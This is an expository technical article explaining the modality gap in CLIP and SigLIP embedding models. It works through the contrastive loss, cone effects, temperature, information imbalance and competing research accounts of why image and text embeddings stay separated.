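# The modality gap and shared image-text directions in multimodal embedding models

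## How CLIP embeds images and text, and the separation found between them

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pretraining), a model OpenAI published in 2021, turns an image or a piece of text into an *embedding*, a fixed-length list of numbers. An image and a description that fits it get similar embeddings. People use CLIP to search photographs by typing a sentence, or to sort images into categories using only the category names. It is also a component of image generators, video models and chat systems that accept pictures (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance*, 2026). Its best-known relative is SigLIP, which Google DeepMind published in 2023.

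Both models put images and text into one shared space, but *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reported that CLIP's image embeddings occupy one region of that space and its text embeddings a completely separate one. A photograph of a dog therefore does not sit right beside the words "a photo of a dog". The paper named this separation the *modality gap*, a modality being a kind of data such as images, text or video. The gap's implications for the idea of a shared space depend on how these models produce embeddings and on what their training rewards.

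### Two networks and one loss

CLIP is a *dual encoder*. One network receives only images and another receives only text, and each ends in a matrix that maps its output into a space of the same dimension. *TowerBridge* (Alomari, Atabuzzaman and Thomas, 2026) gives the embedding of an image $x$ as $e_v = W_v h_v(x)$ and that of a caption $y$ as $e_t = W_t h_t(y)$. Here $h_v$ and $h_t$ are transformers, the standard type of neural network for both images and text, and $W_v$ and $W_t$ are the final matrices. The shared space has 512 dimensions in CLIP's ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 versions, which use a base-size vision transformer that cuts the image into patches 32 or 16 pixels wide, respectively. In other version names, L and H mark larger sizes.

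The model then divides each vector by its length, so every embedding has length one and lies on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions. For two such vectors, the dot product (multiply the entries position by position, then add) equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. To find the best caption for a photograph, one computes this cosine between the photograph and each candidate caption and picks the caption with the highest value.

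Training works on images paired with the text that accompanied them on the web. Each step takes a batch of $N$ pairs and fills an $N \times N$ table with the cosines between all images and all texts. The $N$ cells on the diagonal belong to matched pairs and the other $N^2 - N$ to mismatched ones. The tables of training settings in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, give a batch size of 32,768, which makes just over a billion mismatched pairs per step. The *contrastive loss*, the quantity that training drives down, is low when the diagonal stands out from the rest. With $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $y_j$ for that of text $j$, its image-to-text half is

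$$\mathcal{L}_{I \to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i \cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i \cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

The fraction is a softmax, which converts the cosines between one image and all $N$ texts into shares that add up to one. The loss is small when the share of the image's own text is close to one. A second term does the same for each text over all $N$ images, and the full loss is the average of the two terms.

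The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how much small differences in cosine matter. If an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption, and 0.25 and 0.20 with two others, the right caption gets a 35% share at $\tau = 1$, barely more than a third. At $\tau = 1/100$ it gets 99.3%. CLIP learned its temperature during training and ended at 1/100. The 2021 settings list a maximum temperature of 100, which must refer to the multiplier $1/\tau$, so training pushed the multiplier to its limit.

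*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduces SigLIP, which drops the softmax and predicts separately, for each cell of the table, whether the text belongs to the image. The model multiplies the cosine by a learned scale, adds a learned offset, and passes the result $s$ through the sigmoid function $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which yields a number between 0 and 1. A matched pair adds $-\log \sigma(s)$ to the loss and a mismatched pair adds $-\log \sigma(-s)$. No cell's contribution depends on the other cells, so Zhai and colleagues could vary the batch size freely. They tried batches of up to a million pairs and found about 32,000 sufficient.

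The change in loss may affect behaviour. CLIP-type models usually score a human-written caption above an altered copy that names a different object, whereas SigLIP's base model does so at a rate near chance. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) attributes this difference to the loss, since the softmax trains directly on rankings within a batch. This explanation is a conjecture, because the two families also differ in their training data.

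### Directions, means and projections

A toy version in three dimensions is enough to introduce the geometry. Suppose a model has produced these four embeddings:

| Input | Embedding |
|---|---|
| photo of a dog | (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| photo of a boat | (0.6, 0, 0.8) |
| caption "a dog" | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) |
| caption "a boat" | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) |

Each embedding has length one, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. A *direction* is a vector of length one used only for where it points, such as the first axis, (1, 0, 0). The dot product of an embedding with a direction is its *projection* onto that direction, which measures how far the embedding extends along it. In this example, both photos project to 0.6 on the first axis and both captions to −0.6, so the first axis encodes only modality.

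Averaging the photo vectors entry by entry gives their *mean*, (0.6, 0.4, 0.4). The mean of the captions is (−0.6, 0.4, 0.4). The *gap vector* is the image mean minus the text mean, which is (1.2, 0, 0) and has length 1.2.

A *subspace* is the set of all points that can be reached by combining a few directions, such as a line or plane through the origin or its counterpart in higher dimensions. In this example, the second and third axes span a plane that holds all the content. To "project out" the first axis means to set the first entry to zero, which turns both the photo of the dog and its caption into (0, 0.8, 0). Real embeddings are much less tidy, and only experiments can show how closely they match content plus a constant for each modality.

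### The gap and the two cones

Liang and colleagues used CLIP to embed 5,000 image-caption pairs from the validation set of MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. They subtracted the mean text embedding from the mean image embedding and got a gap vector of length 0.82. The means of two sets of unit vectors can be at most 2 apart. If both encoders spread their outputs evenly over the sphere, both means would be near the origin and the distance between them would be close to 0.

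UMAP, a method that draws embeddings as a flat map and tries to keep neighbours together, also showed the images and texts in two separate groups. The same happened with models that pair text with video, medical images or the amino-acid sequences of proteins, so the separation is not specific to photographs. UMAP distorts distances, so these maps are evidence that the separation recurs, but they can't be used to measure its size.

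Such a gap requires each encoder to concentrate its embeddings in part of the sphere, since two sets that covered the whole sphere would overlap. Liang and colleagues checked for this by computing the cosine similarity between every pair of 5,000 embeddings from the same network. Most of these pairs are unrelated.

| Pre-trained network | Average cosine | Lowest cosine |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (image classifier) | 0.56 | 0.23 |
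| CLIP's vision transformer | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| CLIP's text transformer | 0.51 | 0.01 |

The embeddings of even the least similar inputs never pointed in opposite directions. A set of embeddings like this lies in a *cone*, a limited range of directions around a central one. The networks themselves produce these cones, even before training.

An average cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, which is narrow in 512 dimensions. Two random directions in that space have a cosine of 0 on average, with a typical deviation of only $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.044$, so an average of 0.47 is more than ten times the typical deviation.

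Liang and colleagues use surface areas to show how narrow the cone of embeddings is. The angle whose cosine is 0.56 is about 56 degrees, or 15.5% of a circle. A cap of that width covers 5.8% of an ordinary sphere by their formula (they print 3.34%), and less than one part in $2^{512}$ of a sphere in 512 dimensions. The calculation somewhat overstates the narrowness because it assumes the embeddings lie 28 degrees from the centre of their cone. Embeddings with an average cosine of 0.56 lie about 42 degrees from the centre, because their cosine with the central direction is $\sqrt{0.56} \approx 0.75$. The cone is still very narrow, since a cap wide enough to reach them covers less than one part in $2^{300}$ of the sphere.

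The width of a cone also depends on the encoder's inputs. Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, measure concentration by the length $R$ of the mean embedding, which is near 0 when the directions cancel out and 1 when they all coincide. The square of $R$ is the average cosine over all pairs. For CLIP's image embeddings, they found $R = 0.691$ on COCO-QA, a set of everyday photographs with questions. This gives an average cosine of 0.48, close to the older 0.47. On a set of retina photographs, which look much alike, the same encoder's embeddings formed a much narrower cone, with $R = 0.986$ and an average cosine of 0.97.

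The average cosines also determine the distance between the means. Write $m_I$ and $m_T$ for the mean image and mean text embedding. Then

$$\|m_I - m_T\|^2 = m_I \cdot m_I + m_T \cdot m_T - 2\, m_I \cdot m_T$$

The term $m_I \cdot m_I$ is the average cosine over all pairs of images, $m_T \cdot m_T$ is the same average for texts, and $m_I \cdot m_T$ is the average over all pairs of one image and one text. The within-modality averages include each item paired with itself, but with 5,000 items these self-pairs are only one pair in 5,000. If we call the three averages $a$, $b$ and $c$, the squared distance is $a + b - 2c$.

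With round numbers, let unrelated images have an average cosine of 0.5, unrelated texts 0.5 as well, and images with texts 0.15. The squared distance is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.7, and the distance is 0.84. That is almost the gap in CLIP. Running the sum backwards from 0.47, 0.51 and 0.82 gives an average cosine between images and texts of about 0.15, provided the three figures describe the same model and layer. (A reader who goes back to *Mind the Gap* should know that it gives $2(1-\cos)$ as the Euclidean distance between two unit vectors. That expression is the squared distance.)

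In this formula, the gap depends almost entirely on the similarity between *unrelated* inputs. Only 5,000 of the 25 million image-text combinations that 5,000 pairs allow are matches, so they hardly affect $c$. The means coincide exactly when $c$ equals the average of $a$ and $b$, that is, when a random image and a random text are as similar on average as two random inputs of the same kind.

### Measuring the gap

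The most common measure of the gap is the distance between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding. Its main weakness is that it ignores which caption belongs to which image. Shuffling all the captions would leave the distance unchanged, though the model would become useless for search. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) similarly notes that a distance of zero does not imply aligned embeddings. The measure also ignores scale. A distance of 0.4 is large between two tight clusters but small between two broad ones, which makes it difficult to compare models whose cones differ in width.

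Another way to measure the separation is to train a linear classifier, which draws one flat boundary through the space, and count how often it correctly tells image embeddings from text embeddings. In contrastive models, it tends to be right every time. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Two Effects, One Trigger* that just two raw coordinates separate the modalities perfectly on MSCOCO.

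Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, measure separation with AUC, which is closely related to classifier accuracy. It is the probability that a random embedding of one modality lies further along a given direction than a random embedding of the other. The AUC was 1.0 along the direction in which the pooled embeddings vary most. It averaged 0.500, or chance level, along 460 random directions, so the perfect separation is specific to a particular direction and not an automatic result of high dimension. However, AUC does not measure the size of the gap. Two clusters that are very close together still score 1.0 if each is narrower than the distance between them, and AUC cannot rank models that all score 1.0.

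Schrodi and colleagues proposed the *relative modality gap* to repair the distance between means. It takes the average distance between matched images and texts, $m$, and relates it to the average distance between different items of the same modality, $w$:

$$\text{RMG} = \frac{m}{m + w}$$

The distance is one minus the cosine, halved so that it runs from 0 to 1. If matched pairs in the worked example have a cosine of 0.3, then $m = (1 - 0.3)/2 = 0.35$ and $w = (1 - 0.5)/2 = 0.25$, and the relative gap is 0.35/0.60, or about 0.58. Because $w$ is in the denominator, the measure adjusts for how much of the sphere the embeddings use. Shuffling the captions would change the measure, because $m$ covers only true pairs.

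The relative gap cannot distinguish modalities that are displaced from ones that are merely badly paired. If a model's images and texts filled the same region but were paired at random, a matched pair would be as far apart as any two items. Then $m$ would equal $w$ and the relative gap would be 0.5, not far below the 0.58 of a model with a large offset and sensible matching. It makes sense to report the relative gap together with the distance between means, though neither describes how the two clouds differ in shape.

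### Why retrieval works all the same

The separation surprised people because CLIP's training seems designed to prevent it. The loss rewards a high cosine for matched pairs, so after hundreds of millions of examples one would expect an image and its caption to be close together. Yet in the worked example, an image has a cosine of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.5 with an unrelated image. In *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask why matching individual pairs fails to match the overall distributions of image and text embeddings.

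The separation is much less surprising given that CLIP's loss only compares cosines between images and texts with one another. Subtracting the same constant from all of them shrinks the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor, so the loss stays the same. A matched pair needs a cosine well above those of the mismatched pairs, but it doesn't have to reach 1 or any other particular value. At a temperature of 1/100, a margin of 0.1 already gives the matched text about 22,000 times the weight of a mismatched one.

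In the toy embeddings, the photo of the dog has a cosine of 0.28 with "a dog" and −0.36 with "a boat", a margin of 0.64. Changing the first entry of both captions from −0.6 to 0.6 closes the gap and raises the cosines to 1 and 0.36. Both rise by 0.72, so the margin is still 0.64 and the contrastive loss doesn't change. Search results don't change either, because a search for the caption that best matches a photo ranks captions only against other captions.

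SigLIP's loss lacks this cancellation because it treats each pair's score separately, but its learned offset can have the same effect. If all image-text cosines dropped by a constant, a matching change in the offset would restore every score.

Real embeddings of one modality do not all project to the same value on the modality direction, so the cancellation is approximate in practice and the gap can shift some rankings. The argument also covers only the case where all candidates belong to one modality. In a single index of photos and captions, a search with the photo of the dog ranks the photo of the boat (cosine 0.36) above the dog photo's own caption (0.28). Sharma and Saxena observed this kind of sorting in real models with mixed indexes.

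### Newer and larger models

Liang and colleagues studied models from 2022 and earlier, and later work has found the gap in nearly every model of this kind. Sharma and Saxena's AUC of 1.0 holds for three versions of CLIP (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14) and for the Base and Large versions of SigLIP, across 23 combinations of encoder and dataset. They estimated the direction on one half of the data and tested it on the other, so the perfect score is not an artefact of fitting. The modalities remain separate in SigLIP even though it replaces CLIP's softmax with a sigmoid.

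Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined six models, including SigLIP's successor SigLIP2, in *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*. They conclude that the difference in means explains most of the gap but not the whole mismatch between the two distributions. Specialised training seems to narrow the gap somewhat. Restrepo and colleagues found separate image and text means in all four of their models, but the two trained on medical data, BioMedCLIP and MedSigLIP, had smaller separations than the general ones on all eight datasets, including photographs of food and rooms.

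Char and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence on how encoder size affects the gap. They trained every combination of five image encoders (10 to 352 million parameters) and six text encoders (3 to 145 million) from scratch, keeping the data and the 512-dimensional shared space fixed. They then measured the distance between the mean image and text embeddings on 5,000 MSCOCO images with one caption each. For the models trained on CC12M, a collection of about 11 million web images with text, the gap shrank fairly steadily as either encoder grew. With the two largest image encoders, it rose again only slightly at the largest text encoders, although they call the curve U-shaped in their plot's caption.

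With most image encoders, a larger text encoder moved matched images and texts further apart despite the smaller gap. It also spread the embeddings of each modality more evenly over the sphere. The formula $a + b - 2c$ may explain how these results fit together. When embeddings spread out, the average cosines within each modality, $a$ and $b$, fall, so the distance between the means can shrink even as matched pairs move apart. On this reading, the larger models have wider cones, and the smaller gap is largely a by-product. Char and colleagues do not draw this inference, but they note that the gap did not rise and fall with their models' accuracy.

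Schrodi and colleagues surveyed 98 off-the-shelf models and found at most a slight tendency for models with larger gaps to perform better. They attributed this to common causes such as model size. Size can explain it only if the larger models in their sample tended to have larger gaps, the reverse of the trend in Char and colleagues' controlled grid. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Char and colleagues held training data and the dimension of the shared space constant, while published models differ in both. The models in the grid are also small by current standards, with at most 497 million parameters each, so they provide little evidence about whether the gap would keep shrinking in larger models.

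Neither greater scale nor better retrieval seems to have eliminated the gap so far. Cai and colleagues found that published models with several types of image network had both strong retrieval and a measurable gap. In 2026, Alomari and colleagues still found a gap in CLIP checkpoints as large as ViT-H/14, and removing it made retrieval worse on every checkpoint they tried.

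## Why training leaves the two kinds of embedding apart

The loss tolerates a gap, but that doesn't explain why one exists. Researchers have attributed the gap to the random weights that training starts from, the low temperature, gradients that vanish in some dimensions, captions that omit most of what an image shows, and the use of two separate encoders. Experiments that remove these causes one at a time suggest that the gap can arise in two ways. The two kinds of embedding can start in different regions and stay there, or they can start in the same region and drift apart if the temperature is low and the two inputs of a pair don't share all their information.

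### Cones before training

Neural networks concentrate their outputs in a cone even before training. Liang and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.99 between embeddings from a ResNet with random weights, compared with 0.56 for the trained network. Untrained networks also produced cones when the images and captions were replaced with random noise, so the uneven word frequencies that earlier work on language models had blamed for such cones can't be the whole explanation.

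The main cause seems to be the nonlinear function that follows each layer's matrix multiplication. A common one, ReLU, replaces every negative entry with zero. Two random vectors with many entries have a cosine near 0, but after they pass through a random matrix and a ReLU, neither has a negative entry and their expected cosine is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. A second such layer raises it to 0.49 and a third to 0.60. In Liang and colleagues' tests with random layers of width 512, there was little cone effect without a nonlinear function, while two layers with a sigmoid raised the average cosine to 0.99. They also prove that a random ReLU layer raises the cosine between two vectors with a probability that approaches one as the layer gets wider, provided the vectors have similar lengths and are not already almost parallel. The proof covers only plain stacks of layers, so the evidence for transformers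 such as CLIP's is the cones measured in them.

The random weights also determine where the cone points. When Liang and colleagues initialised the same model 25 times and gave it the same MSCOCO data each time, the embeddings formed 25 separate groups in a UMAP plot. The two networks in a dual encoder each start with their own random weights, so their outputs would start apart even if the networks had the same design and received the same inputs.

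To see whether this starting gap matters, Liang and colleagues trained two models from scratch on MSCOCO at a temperature of 1/100. The first began in the usual way, with a distance of 1.19 between the mean image and text embeddings, and ended at 1.30. The second, whose text embeddings were first rotated onto the image embeddings, began at 0.04 and ended at 0.75, which is 57% of the first model's final gap. A gap can therefore form even when the embeddings start together, though starting apart made the final gap larger. Training widened the gap in both runs, although Liang and colleagues describe the loss as preserving it. The exact proportions may not carry over to CLIP, since these runs used batches of 64 pairs and CLIP used 32,768.

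### Directions the gradient does not correct

Training doesn't bring together encoders that start apart. One explanation comes from the *gradient* of the loss with respect to an embedding, which is the direction in which a small move would raise the loss fastest. Training moves the embedding the opposite way.

Write $p(y_j|x_i)$ for the share that text $j$ gets in the softmax of image $i$, and $p(x_i|y_j)$ for the share that image $i$ gets in the softmax of text $j$. Differentiating the full loss with respect to $x_i$ gives

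$$\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N\tau}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(p(y_j|x_i) + p(x_i|y_j)\big)\,y_j - 2y_i\right]$$

The shares $p(y_j|x_i)$ add up to one over all texts. Suppose the shares $p(x_i|y_j)$ that image $i$ receives from all the texts also add up to one. The weights then total 2, and the term $2y_i$ can move inside the sum:

$$\nabla_{x_i}\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{2N\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\big(p(y_j|x_i) + p(x_i|y_j)\big)\,(y_j - y_i)$$

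*Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy, 2024) uses a lemma about gradients to explain why the gap persists. The gradient for an image embedding is a weighted sum of differences between text embeddings. In any dimension where all texts have the same value, those differences are zero, so the gradient doesn't move the image embedding along that dimension. Likewise, text embeddings don't move along a dimension where all images have the same value. The first axis of the toy embeddings is constant within each modality, so the gradient along it is zero and the gap stays.

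Zhang and colleagues introduce the condition on the shares as a mild assumption that all images and texts are equally likely. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, point out that it is a substantive requirement, and that it fails early in training. If the shares that image $i$ receives add up to $S_i$, the bracket gains an extra term $(S_i - 1)y_i$, which does extend along the constant dimensions. However, the $S_i$ average exactly one over the batch, so in a dimension where all texts have the same value these extra terms cancel in the sum. Single images may move along such a dimension, but their mean does not. (This calculation ignores the rescaling of embeddings to length one.)

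An untrained CLIP has many nearly constant dimensions. Zhang and colleagues found that 25 of the 512 directions account for 99% of the variation in its image embeddings, and 230 account for 99% of the variation in its text embeddings. That leaves at least 257 in which neither set varies much. They then built 1,000 artificial pairs with the same pattern, using different constants for the two modalities in the last 257 dimensions, and optimised the embeddings directly for 200,000 steps. The dimensions that varied became aligned, but the distance across the constant ones fell only from 0.99 to 0.82, a decrease they attribute mainly to the rescaling.

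Chowers and colleagues show that the gap doesn't depend on such unused dimensions. They started with two clusters that had equal variance in every direction, and a gap remained after training. A text on the side of its cluster facing the images receives more than its share of their softmax weight, so the gradient pushes it away from them. A text on the far side receives less than its share and moves closer. This flattens the cluster along the gap until the texts barely vary in that direction.

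Two theorems formalise this. The first shows that if each embedding lies within a small distance $\epsilon$ of its modality's mean, and the means are much further apart than $\epsilon$, the gradient approximately shrinks the variance of both sets along the gap. The second concerns training that starts with a direction along which all images have one value and all texts have another. If every image and every text attracts a total share of exactly one from then on, gradient descent reaches a solution in which every image differs from its own text by the same vector, which is at right angles to the variation within either set. The theorem does not establish how closely real embeddings fit this description.

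Chowers and colleagues checked the starting condition on 50 random initialisations of CLIP and found that distances within each modality were much smaller than the distance between the two modalities. In their simulation, the total shares approached one as training went on. The first theorem gives only approximate shrinkage, which doesn't quite meet the second's requirement of exact constancy. Both theorems also treat embeddings as points that the gradient moves freely. In a real encoder, all inputs share the same weights, so an update made for one image changes the embeddings of the others, including in dimensions where their own gradient is zero. In the theory's idealised setting, starting with the modalities apart is enough to produce a gap, even with perfectly matched pairs.

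Once matched pairs stand out clearly, little gradient is left in any direction. With a batch of 32,768 and a temperature of 1/100, an image's loss is below 0.0001 if its cosine similarity with its own caption is 0.2 higher than with any other caption. Zhang and colleagues prove that the margin needed to make the loss negligible shrinks with the temperature, so optimisation can end while an image and its caption are still well apart.

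### Low temperature and pairs in the wrong order

In the toy example, moving the captions onto the photos left the loss unchanged. Liang and colleagues tried the same with CLIP's embeddings of 5,000 MSCOCO pairs. They subtracted a multiple of the gap vector from every image, added it to every text, rescaled everything to length one, and computed the loss for gaps of different sizes. At CLIP's temperature of 1/100, the loss was lowest at the model's original gap of 0.82 and rose as the two sets approached each other. The loss dipped again where the texts had passed through to the opposite side of the images. At higher temperatures, closing the gap reduced the loss.

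Finding the lowest loss at the model's own gap is weak evidence that a gap lowers the loss in general. Everything else about these embeddings had adapted to that gap during training, so shifting them in almost any way would probably raise the loss. Fine-tuning is a better test because it lets the whole model adjust. Liang and colleagues continued CLIP's training at six temperatures from 1/100 to 1, and the final gap was smaller at each higher temperature. At 1/10 and 1, it shrank significantly or closed.

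A small simulation by Liang and colleagues suggests why temperature matters. They placed six image-text pairs on an ordinary sphere, arranging two of them so that each image was closer to the other's text than to its own, and then moved the texts towards the images. The same barrier appeared at low temperature, but it vanished without the two misplaced pairs.

The size of the penalty for ranking a wrong caption above the right one explains this. Suppose an image has only two candidate captions, and its cosine with the wrong one is 0.05 higher than with its own. At $\tau = 1$ the image's loss is 0.72, only slightly more than the 0.69 it would be if the cosines were equal. At $\tau = 1/100$ it is 5.01, so a few such errors can dominate the loss at low temperature. A model that can't rank the captions correctly can still reduce the penalty by shrinking the differences between cosines.

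A gap does shrink them. Let each embedding consist of a content part of length $\delta$ and an offset that depends only on modality, so that $x = (\delta u, \sqrt{1-\delta^2})$ and $y = (\delta v, -\sqrt{1-\delta^2})$, where $u$ and $v$ have length one. Then

$$\frac{x \cdot y}{\tau} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\tau/\delta^2} - \frac{1-\delta^2}{\tau}$$

The last term is the same for every pair, so it cancels in the softmax and leaves the loss computed on the content vectors at temperature $\tau/\delta^2$. A larger offset leaves less length for content and so acts like a higher temperature. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2025) derives a corresponding identity for SigLIP's loss, where the learned bias absorbs the constant.

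For CLIP this softening is moderate. Average cosines of about 0.5 within each modality leave about half of an embedding's squared length for content, which doubles the effective temperature from 0.01 to about 0.02. The gap accounts for only about a third of the other half, since $(0.82/2)^2 \approx 0.17$. The rest comes from an offset shared by images and texts, which softens the loss just as well. The need for softer scores is therefore a good explanation of why the cones are narrow, but a weaker one of why they are apart.

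The same difficulty affects the analysis by Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*. They consider the limit in which the temperature approaches zero. With $a_{ij}$ for the cosine between image $i$ and text $j$, the loss of image $i$ becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_i \approx \frac{\max_j a_{ij} - a_{ii}}{\tau}$$

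In this limit, the loss is zero if the image's own text ranks first and large if it doesn't. Mager and colleagues assume that some ranking errors are irreducible. The loss can then fall only if all the cosines move closer to their mean while keeping their order, which packs the texts into a tight cluster. They equate the modality gap with a tight cluster far from the image. But the limit doesn't imply that the cluster is far from the image, because packing images and texts into a single cone would compress the cosines just as much.

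### What captions leave out

Schrodi and colleagues trace the unavoidable errors to the data. A caption may mention a dog on a beach but omit its breed, the weather and the people behind it. The image encoder can't predict which details the caption will include, so it can't place the image's embedding exactly where the caption's will be. Schrodi and colleagues call this *information imbalance* and argue that it is the main cause of the gap.

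Their first argument is that, because the similarity of matched pairs is capped, the model can reduce its loss only by pushing mismatched pairs apart. Since the loss compares only images with texts, this pushes the two modalities apart. Taken literally, the argument fails for CLIP's loss, because lowering all image-text cosines by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

Their second argument is about entropy, a measure of how evenly the softmax spreads its shares. A model that can't tell which of several captions belongs to an image does best with fairly even shares. It can get them by raising the temperature or by changing the embeddings, but only changing the embeddings allows a different adjustment for each input. To test this, Schrodi and colleagues took a CLIP model trained on full captions and fine-tuned it on captions cut to a quarter of their length. The gap grew considerably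 more with a frozen temperature than with a learnable one, while the entropy ended up similar, as one would expect from the formula for the effective temperature. Schrodi and colleagues do not claim that the gap causes the higher entropy.

They also varied the imbalance directly, using images of handwritten digits that differed in stroke thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. Every caption named the digit, but the number of other attributes listed varied. The more attributes the captions included, the smaller the gap. With complete captions, training closed even a large starting gap, so separate cones at initialisation are not enough to produce a lasting gap. This result is their most direct evidence against Liang and colleagues' account.

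The effect also appears in web data, though less clearly. Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on CC12M with full captions, half captions and quarter captions, and the model with full captions had the smallest gap. They also compared models trained on CommonPool, a collection of raw web pairs for testing data filters, and found that every filter they examined reduced the gap. For the smallest models, the distance between the means on MSCOCO fell from 0.73 to between 0.35 and 0.52, depending on the filter. For the largest, it fell only from 0.875 to 0.849 or 0.862, although the relative gap fell somewhat more, from 0.586 to 0.531 or 0.543. Filtering also changes many other properties of a dataset, so these comparisons are weaker evidence than the results on digits.

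In a smaller exercise, Schrodi and colleagues searched for the best arrangement of two images and two texts on a circle, with two mismatches among six training pairs. They searched a grid in steps of 6 degrees, and the best arrangement they found had a gap. The angles they report fit a temperature of 1. At that temperature, the loss is lowest when each item's cosine with its usual partner exceeds its cosine with the other candidate by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Their arrangement comes within 0.001 of this difference, but an arrangement without a gap can match it exactly, with each text at the same point as its image and the two pairs about 72 degrees apart. The grid's step size therefore favoured the arrangement with a gap over others that are equally good. The example shows that mismatches allow a gap at the optimum, but not that they require one.

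In the other exercise, they drew 1,000 image embeddings and 1,000 text embeddings at random in eight dimensions and optimised them directly. The relative gap fell from 0.499 to 0.006. They take this as evidence that the loss can close a gap, but there was no displacement between the two sets to begin with, because both were spread randomly over the same sphere. The starting value reflects only the random pairing, so the loss only had to match up the pairs.

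Information imbalance is not necessary for a gap either, at least in theory. The artificial pairs of Zhang and colleagues and the clusters of Chowers and colleagues had no missing information, but in both cases a gap remained when the two kinds of embedding started apart.

### Encoders that start in the same place

When the two encoders' embeddings start out apart, it is hard to tell whether the loss can create a gap by itself. In *It's Not a Modality Gap*, Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) tried to remove every other suspected cause at once. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, gave both encoders the same images, and shifted the second encoder's outputs onto the first's before training. They then trained on 2,048 images until the loss reached zero. A linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two encoders' embeddings apart rose from 50% before training to 100% afterward.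 Fahim and colleagues conclude that the two-encoder loss itself creates the separation, and they propose calling it the "contrastive gap".

Two later experiments vary this design. In both, the two encoders start with identical weights. Schrodi and colleagues added a condition in which the second encoder received a randomly cropped and resized version of the image half of the time. Mager and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, gave each encoder its own randomly rotated, cropped and noisy version of the image, and held the temperature fixed at one of 14 values. The table compares the results with those from Liang and colleagues' model that began with almost no gap.

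| Experiment | Inputs of a pair | Final distance between means |
|---|---|---|
| Fahim and colleagues | identical images | 0.06 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | identical images | 0.058 |
| Schrodi and colleagues | second image cropped half of the time | 0.265 |
| Mager and colleagues, $\tau = 0.01$ | two altered versions of a digit | 0.75 |
| Mager and colleagues, $\tau = 0.09$ | two altered versions of a digit | 0.07 |
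| Liang and colleagues, $\tau = 0.01$ | image and caption | 0.75 |

With identical inputs, the loss still creates a gap, but it is only about 7% of CLIP's 0.82. Fahim and colleagues' result doesn't show that the loss alone can produce a gap as large as CLIP's, because perfect classification doesn't measure the gap's size. When Schrodi and colleagues added cropping and changed nothing else, the gap became more than four times as large. When Mager and colleagues raised the temperature to 0.09, the gap fell to a tenth of its size, and at higher temperatures a classifier could not tell the encoders apart. Comparisons between papers are less reliable because the networks and datasets differ.

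These results show that a low temperature and unshared information are together enough to produce a large gap between two encoders, even without text or separate starting points. Neither seems to be enough alone. Mager and colleagues first hypothesized that the loss creates a gap at any temperature, but their own measurements count against this.

The dimension of the embedding space also matters. Fahim and colleagues trained a CLIP model with three-dimensional embeddings on 1,000 image-caption pairs from MSCOCO. The two modalities started in separate cones, stretched into arcs, merged as rings, then spread over the whole sphere with no gap. This model had two encoders, two modalities, separate starting regions and imperfect captions, so these causes together are not enough to leave a gap in three dimensions. A plausible reason is that keeping 1,000 pairs distinct takes up the whole surface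 of an ordinary sphere, which leaves no direction free to separate the modalities.

This affects how much we can conclude from Schrodi and colleagues' digit experiment. They list embedding sizes of 12, 15 and 18 dimensions for their digit models, and spare directions are also scarce at those sizes. Their experiments in 512 dimensions began without a gap. None of the experiments combines real encoders, 512 dimensions, a large starting gap and fully shared information. An experiment with all four would decide between their account and the one based on missing gradients.

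Another test is to change the loss. CLIP's loss never ranks a photo against a caption as matches for the same item. Mager and colleagues swapped some images and texts between the two sides of the similarity table, so that each item was also compared with others of its own modality. When they fine-tuned CLIP on MSCOCO, the distance between the mean image and text embeddings was 0.88 with the ordinary loss, 0.12 with 1% of the items swapped, and 0.05 with half swapped. The modified runs started at a slightly higher temperature (0.02 instead of 0.01), but this is unlikely to explain the difference, since swapping half the items in the digit experiment also kept the distance to 0.09 at a temperature of 0.01.

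Fahim and colleagues got a similar result by adding loss terms that spread out the embeddings of each modality and pull matched pairs together. In their fine-tuning runs, the distance was 0.08 with these terms and 0.66 without them. The lack of comparisons within a modality thus seems to be a necessary part of the explanation at low temperature, but it doesn't explain what creates the gap in the first place.

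### When the scores force a separation

Bangachev and colleagues prove that some sets of cosines require the modalities to be separate. If there are $N$ image-text pairs in $d$ dimensions, with $N$ at least $d + 2$, and every matched pair has a positive cosine and every mismatched pair a negative one, then a flat boundary through the origin separates all the images from at least $N - d$ of the texts. SigLIP2 trained on about $10^{10}$ pairs with about $10^3$ dimensions, so at most about one text in ten million would be an exception.

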